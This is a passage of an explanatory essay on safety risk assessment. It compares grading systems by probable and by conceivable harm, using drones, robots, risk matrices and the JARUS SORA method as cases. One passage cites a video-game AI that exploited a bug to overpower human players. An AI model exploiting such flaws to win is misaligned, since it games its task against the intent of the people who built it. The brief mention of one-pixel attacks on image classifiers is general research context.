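A common mistake is to pair the most severe outcome, death, with the frequency of the malfunction. The risk register then shows a fatal accident every 10,000 flight hours, which overstates the death rate 5,000-fold. In 10 million flight hours, operators would lose control of 1,000 drones and should expect 0.2 deaths, not the 1,000 implied by the register.

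People can easily make this mistake when they assume that software always fails. In a practitioners' forum thread, *Software Risk Management & probability of occurrence as per IEC 62304*, one participant concludes that every software hazard belongs in the highest likelihood class, "Frequent", because the probability of a software failure is 1. But if that class describes how often people come to harm, the participant has left out P2 and everything else that happens after the failure. Medical Device HQ calls the belief that software makes harm 100 per cent probable one of the most misunderstood points in the field.

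The mistake errs on the side of caution, but it exaggerates some risks more than others. If half of a ventilator's failures kill the patient, pairing death with the failure rate overstates the risk only twofold. A drone and a ventilator that fail equally often would look equally deadly, although the ventilator's failures are 2,500 times as likely to kill. A company that trusted the register could spend its safety budget on the wrong machine.

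This mistake also hides the benefit of some safeguards. A parachute that halves the chance of death after a loss of control halves the real death rate, but the mistaken figure doesn't change because the drone loses control just as often. Only a more reliable drone would improve the figure, so an operator might buy a better vision system instead of a parachute, even if the parachute would save more lives for the money.

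The opposite mistake is to pair the malfunction's frequency with only its most likely outcome. For the drone, that gives one harmless crash per 10,000 hours and no deaths. Pairing each severity with its own frequency avoids both mistakes.

### Keeping more than one outcome

A single grade is convenient for choosing how rigorously to develop a system, but it leaves out most of the calculation behind it. Analysts who need to compare risks can keep more of that calculation.

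One way to work out a severity grade is to assign a likelihood to each severity level, compare each likelihood with a limit, and choose the level whose likelihood exceeds its limit by the most. The limits in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Drone's rate per flight hour | Limit per flight hour | Rate divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1.2 in a million | 10 in a million | 0.12 |
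| Serious injury | 2.8 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 2.8 |
| Death | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 2 |

Serious injuries exceed their limit by the most, even though death is worse. An operator who looked only at deaths might stop after halving the number of malfunctions, but serious injuries would still be 40 per cent above their limit. EUROCONTROL applies the same principle by setting a target for every effect.

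Expected harm combines all the outcomes into one number. Analysts weight each outcome by its severity, multiply the weight by the outcome's probability and add up the results. If a minor injury counts as 1, a serious injury as 100 and a death as 1,000, then 10 million flight hours produce 12 + 280 + 200 = 492 units of harm, mostly from serious injuries. If a death counts as 10,000, the total is 2,292, mostly from deaths. The choice of weights can therefore determine which safeguard looks best.

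Expected harm can also be the same for very different machines. With the first set of weights, a machine that bruises someone every time it malfunctions has the same expected harm per malfunction as one that kills someone once in every thousand malfunctions. Under the grading rule with a cut-off of 0.1 per cent, the first would get a grade of minor and the second a grade of fatal.

For accidents that can kill several people at once, analysts can plot a curve of how often accidents kill at least N people, with N on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. If the drone fleet flies 10 million hours a year, the curve starts at 0.2 fatal accidents a year, or one every five years. If one fatal accident in 100 is a motorway pile-up that kills three or more people, the curve falls to one accident every 500 years at three deaths. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and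 make it steeper to show that one accident with 100 deaths is less acceptable than 100 accidents with one death each. Adding up the curve's height at one death, two deaths, three deaths and so on gives the expected number of deaths per year.

The grading rule uses a simpler curve of the same kind, which shows the probability that a malfunction will cause harm of each severity or worse. Analysts draw a horizontal line at the cut-off probability, and the grade is the highest severity at which the curve is on or above that line. They ignore the rest of the curve, so two drones can have the same grade even if one is ten times as likely to kill.

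### Risk matrices and their critics

Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid with one on each axis and a risk level in each cell. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, includes the matrix among its recommended methods. Its version multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score, each usually from 1 to 5. In its example, a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1 per cent and 5 means a chance above 90 per cent. A severity of 1 is a mild inconvenience, and 5 is a death or financial damage of more than about $10 million.

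On these scales, a death with a probability of 0.9 per cent scores 1 × 5 = 5. A mild inconvenience that is almost certain scores 5 × 1 = 5, so the two have equal priority. The drone's fatal outcome, with a probability of 0.0002, also scores 5, and would even if it were a thousand times less likely. Critics call this range compression. It matters most for rare, severe harms, which safety analysts most need to tell apart.

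*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, one of which is that a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. In an example Krisper takes from Anthony Cox, a leading critic of matrices, one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent under MIL-STD-882C, the 1993 US military standard. The small leak has negligible severity and is rated a medium risk, while the large one is rated high. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

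The example is convincing if the damage depends on the total amount of fuel. But if ten pounds at once can start a fire and an ounce simply evaporates, the matrix may have ranked the leaks correctly, though only by luck, because the grid doesn't represent that difference.

The numbers on such scales are also only ranks. They show which harm is worse but not by how much, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet people readily multiply the 3 and 2 that replace them. One common form of failure mode and effect analysis multiplies in a third score for how easily someone can detect the problem. A good detection score can greatly reduce the total without making the hazard any smaller.

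Borderline cases are also hard to classify. The car industry's ISO 26262 has one exposure class for situations that most drivers meet a few times a year and another for those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It isn't clear which class covers a situation that arises eight times a year. Krisper estimates that moving down one integrity level, from D to C, can halve the development effort, so a manufacturer has a strong reason to argue for the lower class.

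According to Krisper, Cox also showed that matrices can do worse than random guessing when the two factors are negatively correlated. Many machines have this correlation, since their severe accidents tend to be rarer than their mild ones.

Defenders of ranked scales reply that precise numbers often don't exist. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing harms from AI, ranks severity because the people judging it have different perspectives, and because there may be no meaningful way to measure the distance between psychological, financial and physical harms. This is a good argument for ranking harms and against using expected harm, which depends on those distances, but it doesn't justify multiplying the ranks. The grading rule avoids the problem by comparing a probability with a cut-off, without doing arithmetic on severity.

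Krisper would abandon matrices. Analysts would instead estimate a realistic range for each quantity, simulate many combinations, and compare the resulting curve of losses with the losses they are willing to accept. Krisper's research group is developing a tool to do this, so it has a stake in replacing matrices, but the fuel example doesn't depend on that. Krisper also accepts that numbers don't solve every problem, since a team that forgets a hazard will leave it out of a simulation as easily as out of a matrix.

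*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for general-purpose AI that comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this works poorly for modern AI, because engineers cannot easily divide it into parts with known failure rates and its behaviour may change with each new version. They therefore have assessors trace the paths from a system's abilities to a harm, estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

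Bands like these can be enough to set a grade. Suppose the drone's analysts know only that the probability of death, given loss of control, is between one in 100,000 and one in 2,000. If the cut-off is 0.1 per cent, the whole range is below it, so they can exclude death without a better estimate. If the cut-off is 0.01 per cent, it falls within the range, so the grade could be serious or fatal, and the analysts should look for more data or choose the higher grade.

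### Robots that plan for their own failures

Analysts normally work out the chain from malfunction to harm before a machine goes into use. A robot could also do this as it moves, and choose actions that would do less damage if something went wrong. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for household robots. In one example, a robot carrying a bottle of hot water past a person holds the bottle further away, so that the water is less likely to scald the person if the robot drops it.

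They assume that some failures are inevitable and make no attempt to estimate how often they happen. The robot would choose the path with the lowest total cost:

total cost = movement cost + w × sum of [P(interaction | failure) × severity]

An interaction is an accident that follows a failure and harms a person or damages an object. The sum covers every step of the path, every person or object nearby, and three possible sources of harm: the robot's body, the object it is carrying, and the contents of that object if it is a container. The weight w determines how much extra movement the robot will make to reduce the expected damage. Like the grading rule, the formula assumes that a failure has already happened, but it adds up expected harm instead of selecting the most severe probable outcome.

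Nguyen and colleagues tested the cost calculation in FailBench, a simulator they built. A robot arm had to move an object from one table to another, and the only failure they simulated was dropping it. They estimated the probability of an interaction from how much the carried object would overlap the things beneath it when seen from above. Fragile or important objects had a severity of 10, and ordinary ones 2. They then simulated each of four paths 60 times, with a 25 per cent chance of a drop each time, so each path had about 15 drops.

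| Path | Movement cost | Predicted impact | Impact in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The calculation correctly ranked path 4 as the safest and path 2 as the most harmful, but it put the other two in the wrong order, and its predictions for paths 1 and 2 were about ten times too low. The sizes may not be strictly comparable, since the prediction adds up the possible impact at every step and a real drop happens at only one. But the errors are large enough to change the robot's choice. With w set to 1, path 2 has the lowest total cost based on the predicted impacts, so the robot would choose the path that did the most damage in simulation. With the simulated impacts, path 3 would have the lowest total cost by a wide margin.

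No robot used the method to choose its own path in these experiments. Nguyen and colleagues leave that to future work, along with better models of how objects fall and how people move. The method also assumes that the robot has information about what everything around it is and how easily each thing would be damaged. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI models that interpret images could estimate this.

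If the method worked reliably, it could lower a robot's severity grade, because it would reduce the probability of harm after a failure. It is well suited to a dropped bottle, since the cameras and planning software can still work when the gripper fails. The linen robot's malfunction is harder to handle, because if its network doesn't recognise a person in the corridor, a planner that relies on the same network gets no signal to steer away from them.

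## The arguments for grading by probable harm and for grading by conceivable harm

The mapping drone's grade can be minor, serious or fatal on the same figures, depending on the cut-off, and its operator can't determine by arithmetic which grade to use. Some specialists would grade the drone by what a loss of control will probably do to people, and others by the worst it could do. They disagree partly about what grades are for and partly about how far to trust estimates of rare events.

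### The case for probable harm

The argument for grading by probable harm has four premises:

- Grades exist to direct limited effort to the systems that need it most.
- Almost any physical machine could conceivably kill someone.
- A grade that all systems share doesn't help anyone direct effort.
- Analysts can estimate probable harm well enough to rank systems.

If all four are true, analysts who grade by the worst conceivable outcome defeat the purpose of grading.

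The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for people who buy and run military equipment, supports the premise about limited effort. Early in a project, analysts use a matrix to roughly sort out which safety issues need detailed study. Later they use it to decide how senior the manager who accepts each risk must be, so that senior managers see the main risks without being overwhelmed by the rest.

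But a grade can also set a minimum level of protection. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) recommends conventional safeguards and human oversight wherever an AI controls something that could do a lot of damage. Its example is robotic welding equipment, which has a simple control system but several layers of protection because it could badly injure someone. A minimum is useful even if every machine in the factory has the same grade, as with a rule that any machine strong enough to kill must have an emergency stop. The premise is more convincing for expensive measures, such as a year of extra testing, which a firm can't afford for everything it makes.

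American environmental law offers some evidence that conceivable harm has no natural limit. Federal agencies once had to include a "worst case analysis" in an environmental impact statement if they couldn't get or afford important information. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality dropped this rule in 1986, and the U.S. Supreme Court recounted the reasons in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Critics had told the White House council that an analyst can always make the worst case worse by adding another variable. The risk researcher Paul Slovic wrote that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". Agencies were also spending a lot of time on analyses that their decision-makers didn't find useful.

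The drone's worst case grew in the same way, first when a fuel lorry joined the pile-up and again when the fire reached a coach. Physics sets some limits, since a machine can only release the energy it carries or can set loose. But even a toy drone could startle a cyclist into the path of a bus. Analysts who want to exclude that accident need a reason, and the obvious one is that it is too improbable.

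Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, accepts that grades lose their value if every event gets the same one. When consequences are uncertain, a worst-case analysis gives every event a high severity. Leveson adds that an analysis of the expected case may be too optimistic.

One reply is to make the scale longer. Many scales put all deaths, or all accidents with several deaths, in the top category. If the scale had higher categories for a thousand deaths and for a million, a drone and a nuclear plant would no longer share a grade. This would help a government that regulates both, but not an operator deciding whether to fly a drone over empty fields or over a school playground. If the drone could stray onto a motorway from either route, the worst conceivable outcome is the same for both, and the grade gives the operator no reason to prefer the fields.

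Analysts need less precision to rank systems by probable harm than to measure that harm. They may not know whether a loss of control above a playground kills someone once in 200 times or once in 2,000, but they can be confident that it kills more often there than above a field. Overestimating every system's probable harm by the same factor is also less serious, because it doesn't change the ranking.

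New systems are harder to place in that order. Leveson considers likelihood impossible to predict accurately, partly because people change how and where they use a system. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that experts who know how a matrix works may choose estimates that make a risk look lower, so that managers scrutinise it less. A firm can lower its estimate of a probability from one in 800 to one in 1,200 without anyone noticing, but it would struggle to persuade a regulator that a four-kilogram drone can't kill. Whether probable harm can be known well enough depends on the evidence, so the answer will differ between a drone with a long record and one with a new neural network.

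### Vivid harms and neglected probabilities

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2010) more broadly criticizes people who imagine the worst outcome and act as if it were certain. He argues that they consider only half of the drawbacks and benefits, so they can justify either choice. A plane could crash if airlines fly near volcanic ash, but organs could arrive too late for transplant patients if they don't. A regulator deciding whether to ground a drone that carries blood to rural hospitals faces the same kind of choice, because a patient could die waiting for blood to arrive by van.

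Schneier also objects that this kind of thinking requires anyone who proposes something new to prove that the worst case can't happen, which is impossible. An engineer faces the same difficulty when a standard grades a system by the harm a malfunction "could" cause.

These criticisms apply more to some uses of a severity grade than to others. Analysts can give the drone a fatal grade without treating a death as certain, because they can also record that deaths are rare. But Schneier's objection applies fully to standards where the grade alone determines how rigorously a firm must develop its system, because nobody weighs the small chance of a death against the cost of the extra work.

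In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) gives a psychological reason to be wary of focusing on worst cases. When an outcome provokes strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it is and give too little attention to how likely it is. He describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, the same increase in probability raised the median only from $7 to $10.

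Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful.

| Risk of cancer | Mean payment, plain description | Mean payment, vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 | $132.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $241.30 |

The tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by 173 per cent among students who read the plain description, but by only 81 per cent among those who read the vivid one. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that emotion made the students neglect probability. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports a clearer result, in which a tenfold difference in the arsenic risk made no difference to what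 people would pay when the description was vivid.

A safety panel that pictures a drone falling on a child may also react about as strongly to a probability of one in a million as to one in a hundred. If so, it should agree on a probability cut-off before it discusses that outcome. The evidence is indirect, because the participants were not safety analysts and answered hypothetical questions. Sunstein himself expects experts to pay more attention to probability than the public does.

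Probability neglect can also make people too relaxed. Sunstein cites a study in which people learned that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. They apparently treated the risk as zero. One person may reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will be harmed.

In the magazine article *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests using one bias against the other, since people who are ignoring a danger are more likely to protect themselves if someone directs their attention to the worst case. He also accepts that people who can't assign probabilities at all may do well to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. His objection to focusing on worst cases is therefore strongest for systems with good accident data, and much weaker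 for a new learned component that might fail in ways its developers have never seen.

### The case for conceivable harm

Rare outcomes can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose an AI program controls a chemical plant. One malfunction in 100 kills a worker, and one in 10,000 releases a gas cloud that kills 1,000 people. The expected deaths per malfunction are

1/100 × 1 = 0.01 from the smaller accident

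1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 from the gas cloud

With a cut-off of one in 1,000, analysts would grade the program by the death of one worker and ignore the gas cloud, which accounts for 91 per cent of the expected deaths. The plant's records would probably seem to support that grade. After 500 malfunctions, the owners should expect to have seen about five single deaths, and there is a 95 per cent chance that they would never have seen a gas cloud.

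*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies similar reasoning to AI as a whole, arguing that preparation is very valuable even for improbable new kinds of catastrophe, including any that could curtail humanity's long-term potential.

This argument supports weighting rare disasters by their probability rather than grading by the worst conceivable outcome. If only one malfunction in 10 million released the gas, it would cause 0.0001 expected deaths, a hundredth of those from the smaller accident. The two accidents would cause equal expected deaths if one malfunction in 100,000 released the gas. If the release is rarer than that, a plant manager who thinks only about the gas cloud will neglect the greater danger. A defender of conceivable harm can answer that nobody can tell whether the probability of an accident that has never happened is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, and that a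 wrong guess could kill 1,000 people.

An outcome can also look improbable because analysts assume that its safeguards fail independently. Suppose a drone has a parachute and a system that steers it to an empty landing area, and each fails once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. But if the two safeguards share a battery, and a flat battery causes half of the parachute's failures, both fail together at least once in 200. With a cut-off of one in 1,000, analysts who assumed independence would exclude an outcome that is probable enough to count towards the grade.

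Leveson found this assumption in the official risk assessment of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The assessment considered most failures one at a time, although a pilot who loses several instruments in poor visibility is in far more danger than one who loses any of them on a clear day. The assessors rated a loss of external communications as relatively unlikely, but such a loss contributed to a 1994 accident in which American fighter pilots mistakenly shot down Black Hawks. They also judged a loss of flight displays improbable because the hardware was duplicated. Duplication protects against parts wearing out, but not against a software flaw, because both copies run the same program.

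In another case, a navy relied on the official assessment of a new vessel when putting it into service, and ignored a second analysis that used Leveson's method, STPA, which looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the accident sounds like a scenario that STPA had identified. She calls this evidence anecdotal, and she developed the method herself, but it is still a good reason to distrust an estimate that multiplies several small probabilities together.

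Attackers create a different problem because they look for improbable outcomes, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to what will happen in an attack. A failing drone hits a crowd only if one happens to be below, but someone who has hijacked it can wait for a crowd. Learned components give attackers more opportunities. Williams and Yampolskiy note that changing a single pixel can make an image classifier fail. They also describe an experiment in which researchers chose disturbances deliberately instead of at random and found failures that a system would otherwise be extremely unlikely to meet.

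Attacks seem to be a small share of AI failures. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database and found some malicious intent in eight. In two of those, the "malicious" party was the AI: a video-game program that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and Wikipedia bots that kept undoing each other's edits. But a count of incidents doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack could do, and many of the systems in such a database had little power to hurt anyone.

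Some harm is also permanent. If a cleaning robot bruises people's ankles, its maker can learn from the complaints and slow it down. But correcting a reactor's design after a meltdown doesn't save the land already contaminated. When a firm can't wait to learn from the first accident, it has a stronger reason to prepare for accidents it considers improbable. However, analysts can account for permanence by rating an outcome as more severe, without ignoring its probability. Caution can also cause permanent harm, for example when a patient dies waiting for a transplant.

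### Lee Clarke's defence of thinking in possibilities

In *Worst Cases* (2005), the sociologist Lee Clarke defends what he calls possibilistic thinking, which puts consequences ahead of probabilities. He denies that worrying about improbable events is irrational. In a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, he argues that probability theory suits large disasters poorly because they don't form a meaningful distribution from which to calculate the chance of the next one.

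Clarke's position is more moderate than the one Schneier attacks. He wants possibilistic thinking to balance probabilistic thinking, not replace it. In an interview about the book, Clarke gives the example of airline passengers, who know that a crash is extremely unlikely but also what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both.

This example supports grading severity by the worst probable outcome. The crash is improbable because serious trouble is rare. Once a plane is in serious trouble at that height, many deaths are quite probable, so an analyst who assumes the malfunction and asks what will probably follow would give the aircraft the top grade. Many of the accidents that people cite in favour of worst-case thinking are likewise improbable on any given day, but not once the failure has happened.

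Life insurance, another of Clarke's examples, also supports his argument less than it seems to. He points out that people buy it even though they probably won't die today, and that others call them irresponsible if they don't. But insurers use the probability of death to set the price, and most people would refuse a policy if the price were high enough.

His account of Hurricane Katrina supports his case better. Engineers knew how to prevent the flooding of New Orleans, and social scientists knew how many people would stay behind, but officials still behaved as if nobody could have prepared. Clarke calls the disaster "predictable and predicted". Grading by credible harm should also have led officials to prepare for it. But people may dismiss a credible disaster as merely conceivable when preparing for it is expensive, and a rule that makes them plan for conceivable harm makes it harder to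 avoid preparing that way.

### A cap set by an imagined adversary

Williams and Yampolskiy give a method for assessing conceivable harm. Analysts first list the "targets" that an AI can affect. In a chemical plant, these might be an electrical signal, a valve, the flow through the valve and the reaction downstream. The analysts then assess each target separately, because each has its own consequences.

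For every target, the analysts estimate the maximum possible damage by imagining that a human adversary has taken control of the component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. They use the result as a cap on the harm. Williams and Yampolskiy prefer this to the true worst case, which they consider too remote to be useful because it would be unimaginably unlikely or would need a superhuman AI. They grant that an accident will almost always do much less harm, because most AI failures are not malicious.

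Imagining an adversary in control of the system limits the harms analysts need to consider. Someone who has hijacked the drone can wait for a fuel lorry to pass, but can't make the drone heavier or extend its range. The estimate of harm also doesn't depend on how often the AI fails.

Estimates of the harm from a malfunction can vary enormously, as Williams and Yampolskiy show with a component that controls a nuclear plant's cooling. One analyst says that the plant would lose at most a day's production, because the backup cooling system would prevent permanent damage. Another says that the backup could fail too and the plant could lose its entire core, but that the containment would protect everyone outside. A third points out that the containment could also fail, and a meltdown could then harm millions of people.

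All three analysts could agree on every fact about the plant and differ only in how many safeguards they assume will fail. Imagining an adversary doesn't settle how many to assume. An adversary who controls only the cooling can't disable the backup, which supports the first analyst, but one who waits until engineers have shut the backup down for repairs could destroy the core. Williams and Yampolskiy accept that the harm is very hard to predict and treat the figure as a rough estimate of how much power the AI has over its surroundings.

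A cut-off would at least let the analysts see what they disagree about. Suppose the backup fails in one of every 100 cooling failures, and the containment then fails one time in 1,000. After a cooling failure, the probability of losing the core is 0.01 and that of a release is 0.00001. With a cut-off of one in 1,000, the second analyst's answer, loss of the core, sets the grade. To challenge that grade, the third analyst would have to say whether they dispute the figures or the cut-off.

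Williams and Yampolskiy also apply their method to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. An adversary who controlled its movements could knock over some furniture, or destroy the robot by driving it down stairs or into water. They put the maximum damage at $200 for the robot's movements and $0 for its other target, the cleanliness of the floor.

A similar robot had already done something they had not imagined. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) reports that a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, lay down for a nap on the floor while her robot vacuum was running. It sucked in her hair, and she couldn't switch it off. According to The Irish Times' *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner*, paramedics came to release her, and she lost some hair but soon resumed her daily life. Early reports called the robot a Roomba, but Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department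 Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, added a correction from iRobot, the Roomba's maker, saying the company had not made the robot.

In a footnote, Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the accident did more harm than they had thought possible from such a robot. They had set that maximum by imagining a malicious expert at the controls, but the accident exceeded it during ordinary operation, without a malfunction. They say the accident happened after they wrote their assessment, although newspapers had reported it six years before their paper appeared.

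They had pictured the robot among furniture but not beside a sleeping person, though many South Koreans rest on the floor. Someone collecting data on how people in different countries use their floors might have found this hazard without imagining an adversary. A worst-case grade depends on the imagination of the people who set it, and can be too low as well as too high.

The $200 figure was also not the worst conceivable outcome. An adversary could park the vacuum at the top of a dark staircase, where someone might trip over it and die. If Williams and Yampolskiy had followed their own instructions strictly, they would have included a death in the cap, and the vacuum would have received the same top grade as a lorry on many severity scales. They seem to have stopped at the harm they found plausible, as most analysts probably would.

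### Compromises in use

Analysts can grade both probable and conceivable harm, as ISO 12100 in effect asks machine designers to do. Williams and Yampolskiy record the maximum damage in one column and the risk of a system accident in another. They estimate that risk from how tightly the parts of a system depend on each other and how complex their interactions are. In their assessment of HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, control of navigation and control of life support have the same maximum damage, four lives and $10 billion. But the accident risk is low for navigation and high for life support, so an engineer with time to improve only one would choose life support.

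A drone firm could use the probable grade to decide how much testing to pay for, and the conceivable grade to choose cheap precautions and emergency plans. Managers may ignore a second grade, though, if it doesn't require any action.

American environmental law reached a similar compromise after 1986. Agencies no longer had to construct a worst case, but they still had to use credible scientific evidence to describe consequences that were unlikely but could be severe. A safety panel could likewise record the motorway pile-up, with the evidence for and against it, without basing the grade on it.

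Chemical companies often rate severity and likelihood separately. According to Primatech's *Worst-Case Scenarios in Process Hazard Analysis (PHA)* (2019), analysts usually rate severity as if every safeguard fails, and include the probability of those failures in the likelihood. Suppose the nuclear plant's cooling fails once every ten years. With the figures above, its analysts would base the severity on a meltdown that harms people outside the plant, and put the likelihood at once in a million years. They would also assess the loss of the core alone, which would happen about once in 1,000 years, in case it carried more risk.

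This method accounts for rare disasters without overstating their likelihood. But it works only if someone takes the second step. Under a standard that bases development rigour on severity alone, it amounts to grading by the worst case. It also relies on the safeguards failing independently. If whatever disables the backup also breaches the containment one time in ten, the meltdown's likelihood rises from once in a million years to once in 10,000 years.

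Some practitioners make an exception for passive safeguards, which work without having to move or switch on. When they assign severity, they give credit for a blast wall but not for a water-spray system. For the drone, they would give credit for a soft foam body but not for a parachute, which has to open.

Analysts can also assess malfunctions and attacks separately. *R-BED* applies its formula for failure, harm and severity only to harm that follows a technical failure. It treats misuse as a separate pathway, and does the same for harm from a system that is behaving as its designers intended. The case of the vacuum cleaner that sucked up hair probably belongs in the latter category. Analysts can then grade malfunctions by probable harm, using frequencies, and attacks by what an adversary with a given level of skill and access could achieve. This removes one of the best reasons for grading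 every malfunction by its worst conceivable outcome.

The two assessments still overlap, because an attacker can cause a malfunction, for example by placing a pattern on the ground that confuses the drone's camera. A safeguard may work against an accidental malfunction but not an attack, or the reverse. A radio command that stops the motors helps when the vision system fails, but a hijacker could block it, or send it while the drone is over a crowd. A lighter airframe reduces the harm in both cases.

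## Drones: from any crash could kill to measured injury risk

Regulators of real drones have also had to choose between conceivable and probable harm. The simplest argument for using conceivable harm is that every drone is very dangerous because it might fall, hit someone and kill them.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, come close to making this argument. They compare seven kinds of autonomous system by potential harm, which they define broadly as negative outcomes for individuals or society.

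| System | Potential harm |
|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | None |
| Personal assistant software | Low to medium |
| Home assistant robot | Medium |
| Self-driving car | High |
| Automated trading system | High |
| Driverless train | Very high |
| Unmanned aircraft | Very high |

They base the drone's grade on more than the danger of a falling object. A serious malfunction "might lead to a collision" with a person, a building or another aircraft, which could be carrying passengers. But they give the same grade to everything in the category, from toy quadcopters to autonomous missiles.

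The grades seem to reflect what a failure could do rather than what it usually does. Fisher and colleagues rate driverless trains very high, although they report that a driverless underground system in Nuremberg had run for over a decade without an accident. They treat the vacuum cleaner more leniently, assuming that people know it is there and can avoid it. That assumption did not hold for the woman in South Korea whose robot vacuum sucked in her hair while she was asleep. If they had assumed that people usually avoid drones too, or that nobody is usually underneath, the drone's grade would have been lower.

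Their table is still useful for deciding which industries need strong regulation, because an aviation regulator has to deal with the largest drones as well as the smallest.

### Grading by where the drone comes down

Analysts can classify drone crashes by whether the drone comes down on a person, property or empty ground, as the FAA's severity scale in effect does. But a single flight can pass over all three, so analysts who grade by probable harm also need to know how much of the ground has people on it.

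The machinery standards treat severity and exposure separately, so they can be adapted to this problem. In *Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Analysis and Safety Assessment of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Allouch, Koubâa and colleagues (2019) applied ISO 12100 and ISO 13849 to a delivery drone because they knew of no safety standard for autonomous drones. Aviation authorities have since adopted a method that keeps severity the same for every flight and varies only the chance of harm.

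### How the JARUS method works

JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones, set out version 2.5 of its risk assessment method in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, adopted this version in September 2025, and the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), made it compulsory for new applications from 31 March 2026.

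The method is for flights that are too risky for the lightest rules but don't need the full certification of an airliner. An operator can skip it if the authority considers the drone "harmless", meaning that its worst credible outcome is negligible or minor.

For everyone else, JARUS fixes the harm in advance as the death of someone not involved in the flight, either on the ground or in another aircraft. JARUS chose death because it is well defined and almost always reported. The target for people on the ground is less than one death per million flight hours, which JARUS considers comparable to the risk from crewed aviation. The assessment then determines how much evidence an operator needs that the drone will stay under control.

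Operators start by drawing the area where the drone will fly, with a margin for errors and a buffer in which a failing drone should come down. They then find the drone's ground risk class in a table. These are the columns for smaller drones:

| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground closed to outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
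| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside the method |

Suppose the four-kilogram mapping drone is one metre across and has a top speed of 20 metres per second. A flight over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre is in class 3. But the most densely populated part of the area sets the class, so if the buffer includes the edge of a village with 1,000 people per square kilometre, the whole flight is in class 5. The mapping firm could avoid this by moving the route, but not by promising to fly slowly, because the table uses the drone's maximum speed.

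Operators can then lower the class by reducing the danger to people on the ground. They can subtract one or two points each for flying where people are sheltered indoors, restricting when or where they fly, and using a device such as a parachute that softens the impact. They can subtract one point for watching the ground during the flight. Each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk, and operators need stronger evidence to claim two points than one. If the final class is above 7, the flight is too risky for this method.

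JARUS also has four air classes, from a to d, based on how often the drone is likely to encounter crewed aircraft. The ground and air classes together determine the integrity level it needs, from I to VI. If the mapping drone flies near the village in air class b, where such encounters are uncommon, it needs level IV. A parachute good enough to lower its ground class from 5 to 3 would reduce that to level II. In the busiest air class, the drone would need level VI even over empty farmland, because of the danger to people in other aircraft.

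The level determines how many of 17 safety objectives the operator must show it has met, and how convincingly. The objectives include training, maintenance and recovery from human error. At level I, the operator has to address only eight, each at low robustness, and can generally declare that it has met them. At level VI, all 17 apply at high robustness, which usually means an independent body has to check the evidence.

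JARUS also considers what happens if the drone flies away. Operators estimate how many people live in the surrounding area, out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed or five kilometres, whichever is greater. They use the average population density, not the highest, because JARUS assumes a runaway drone could go in any direction.

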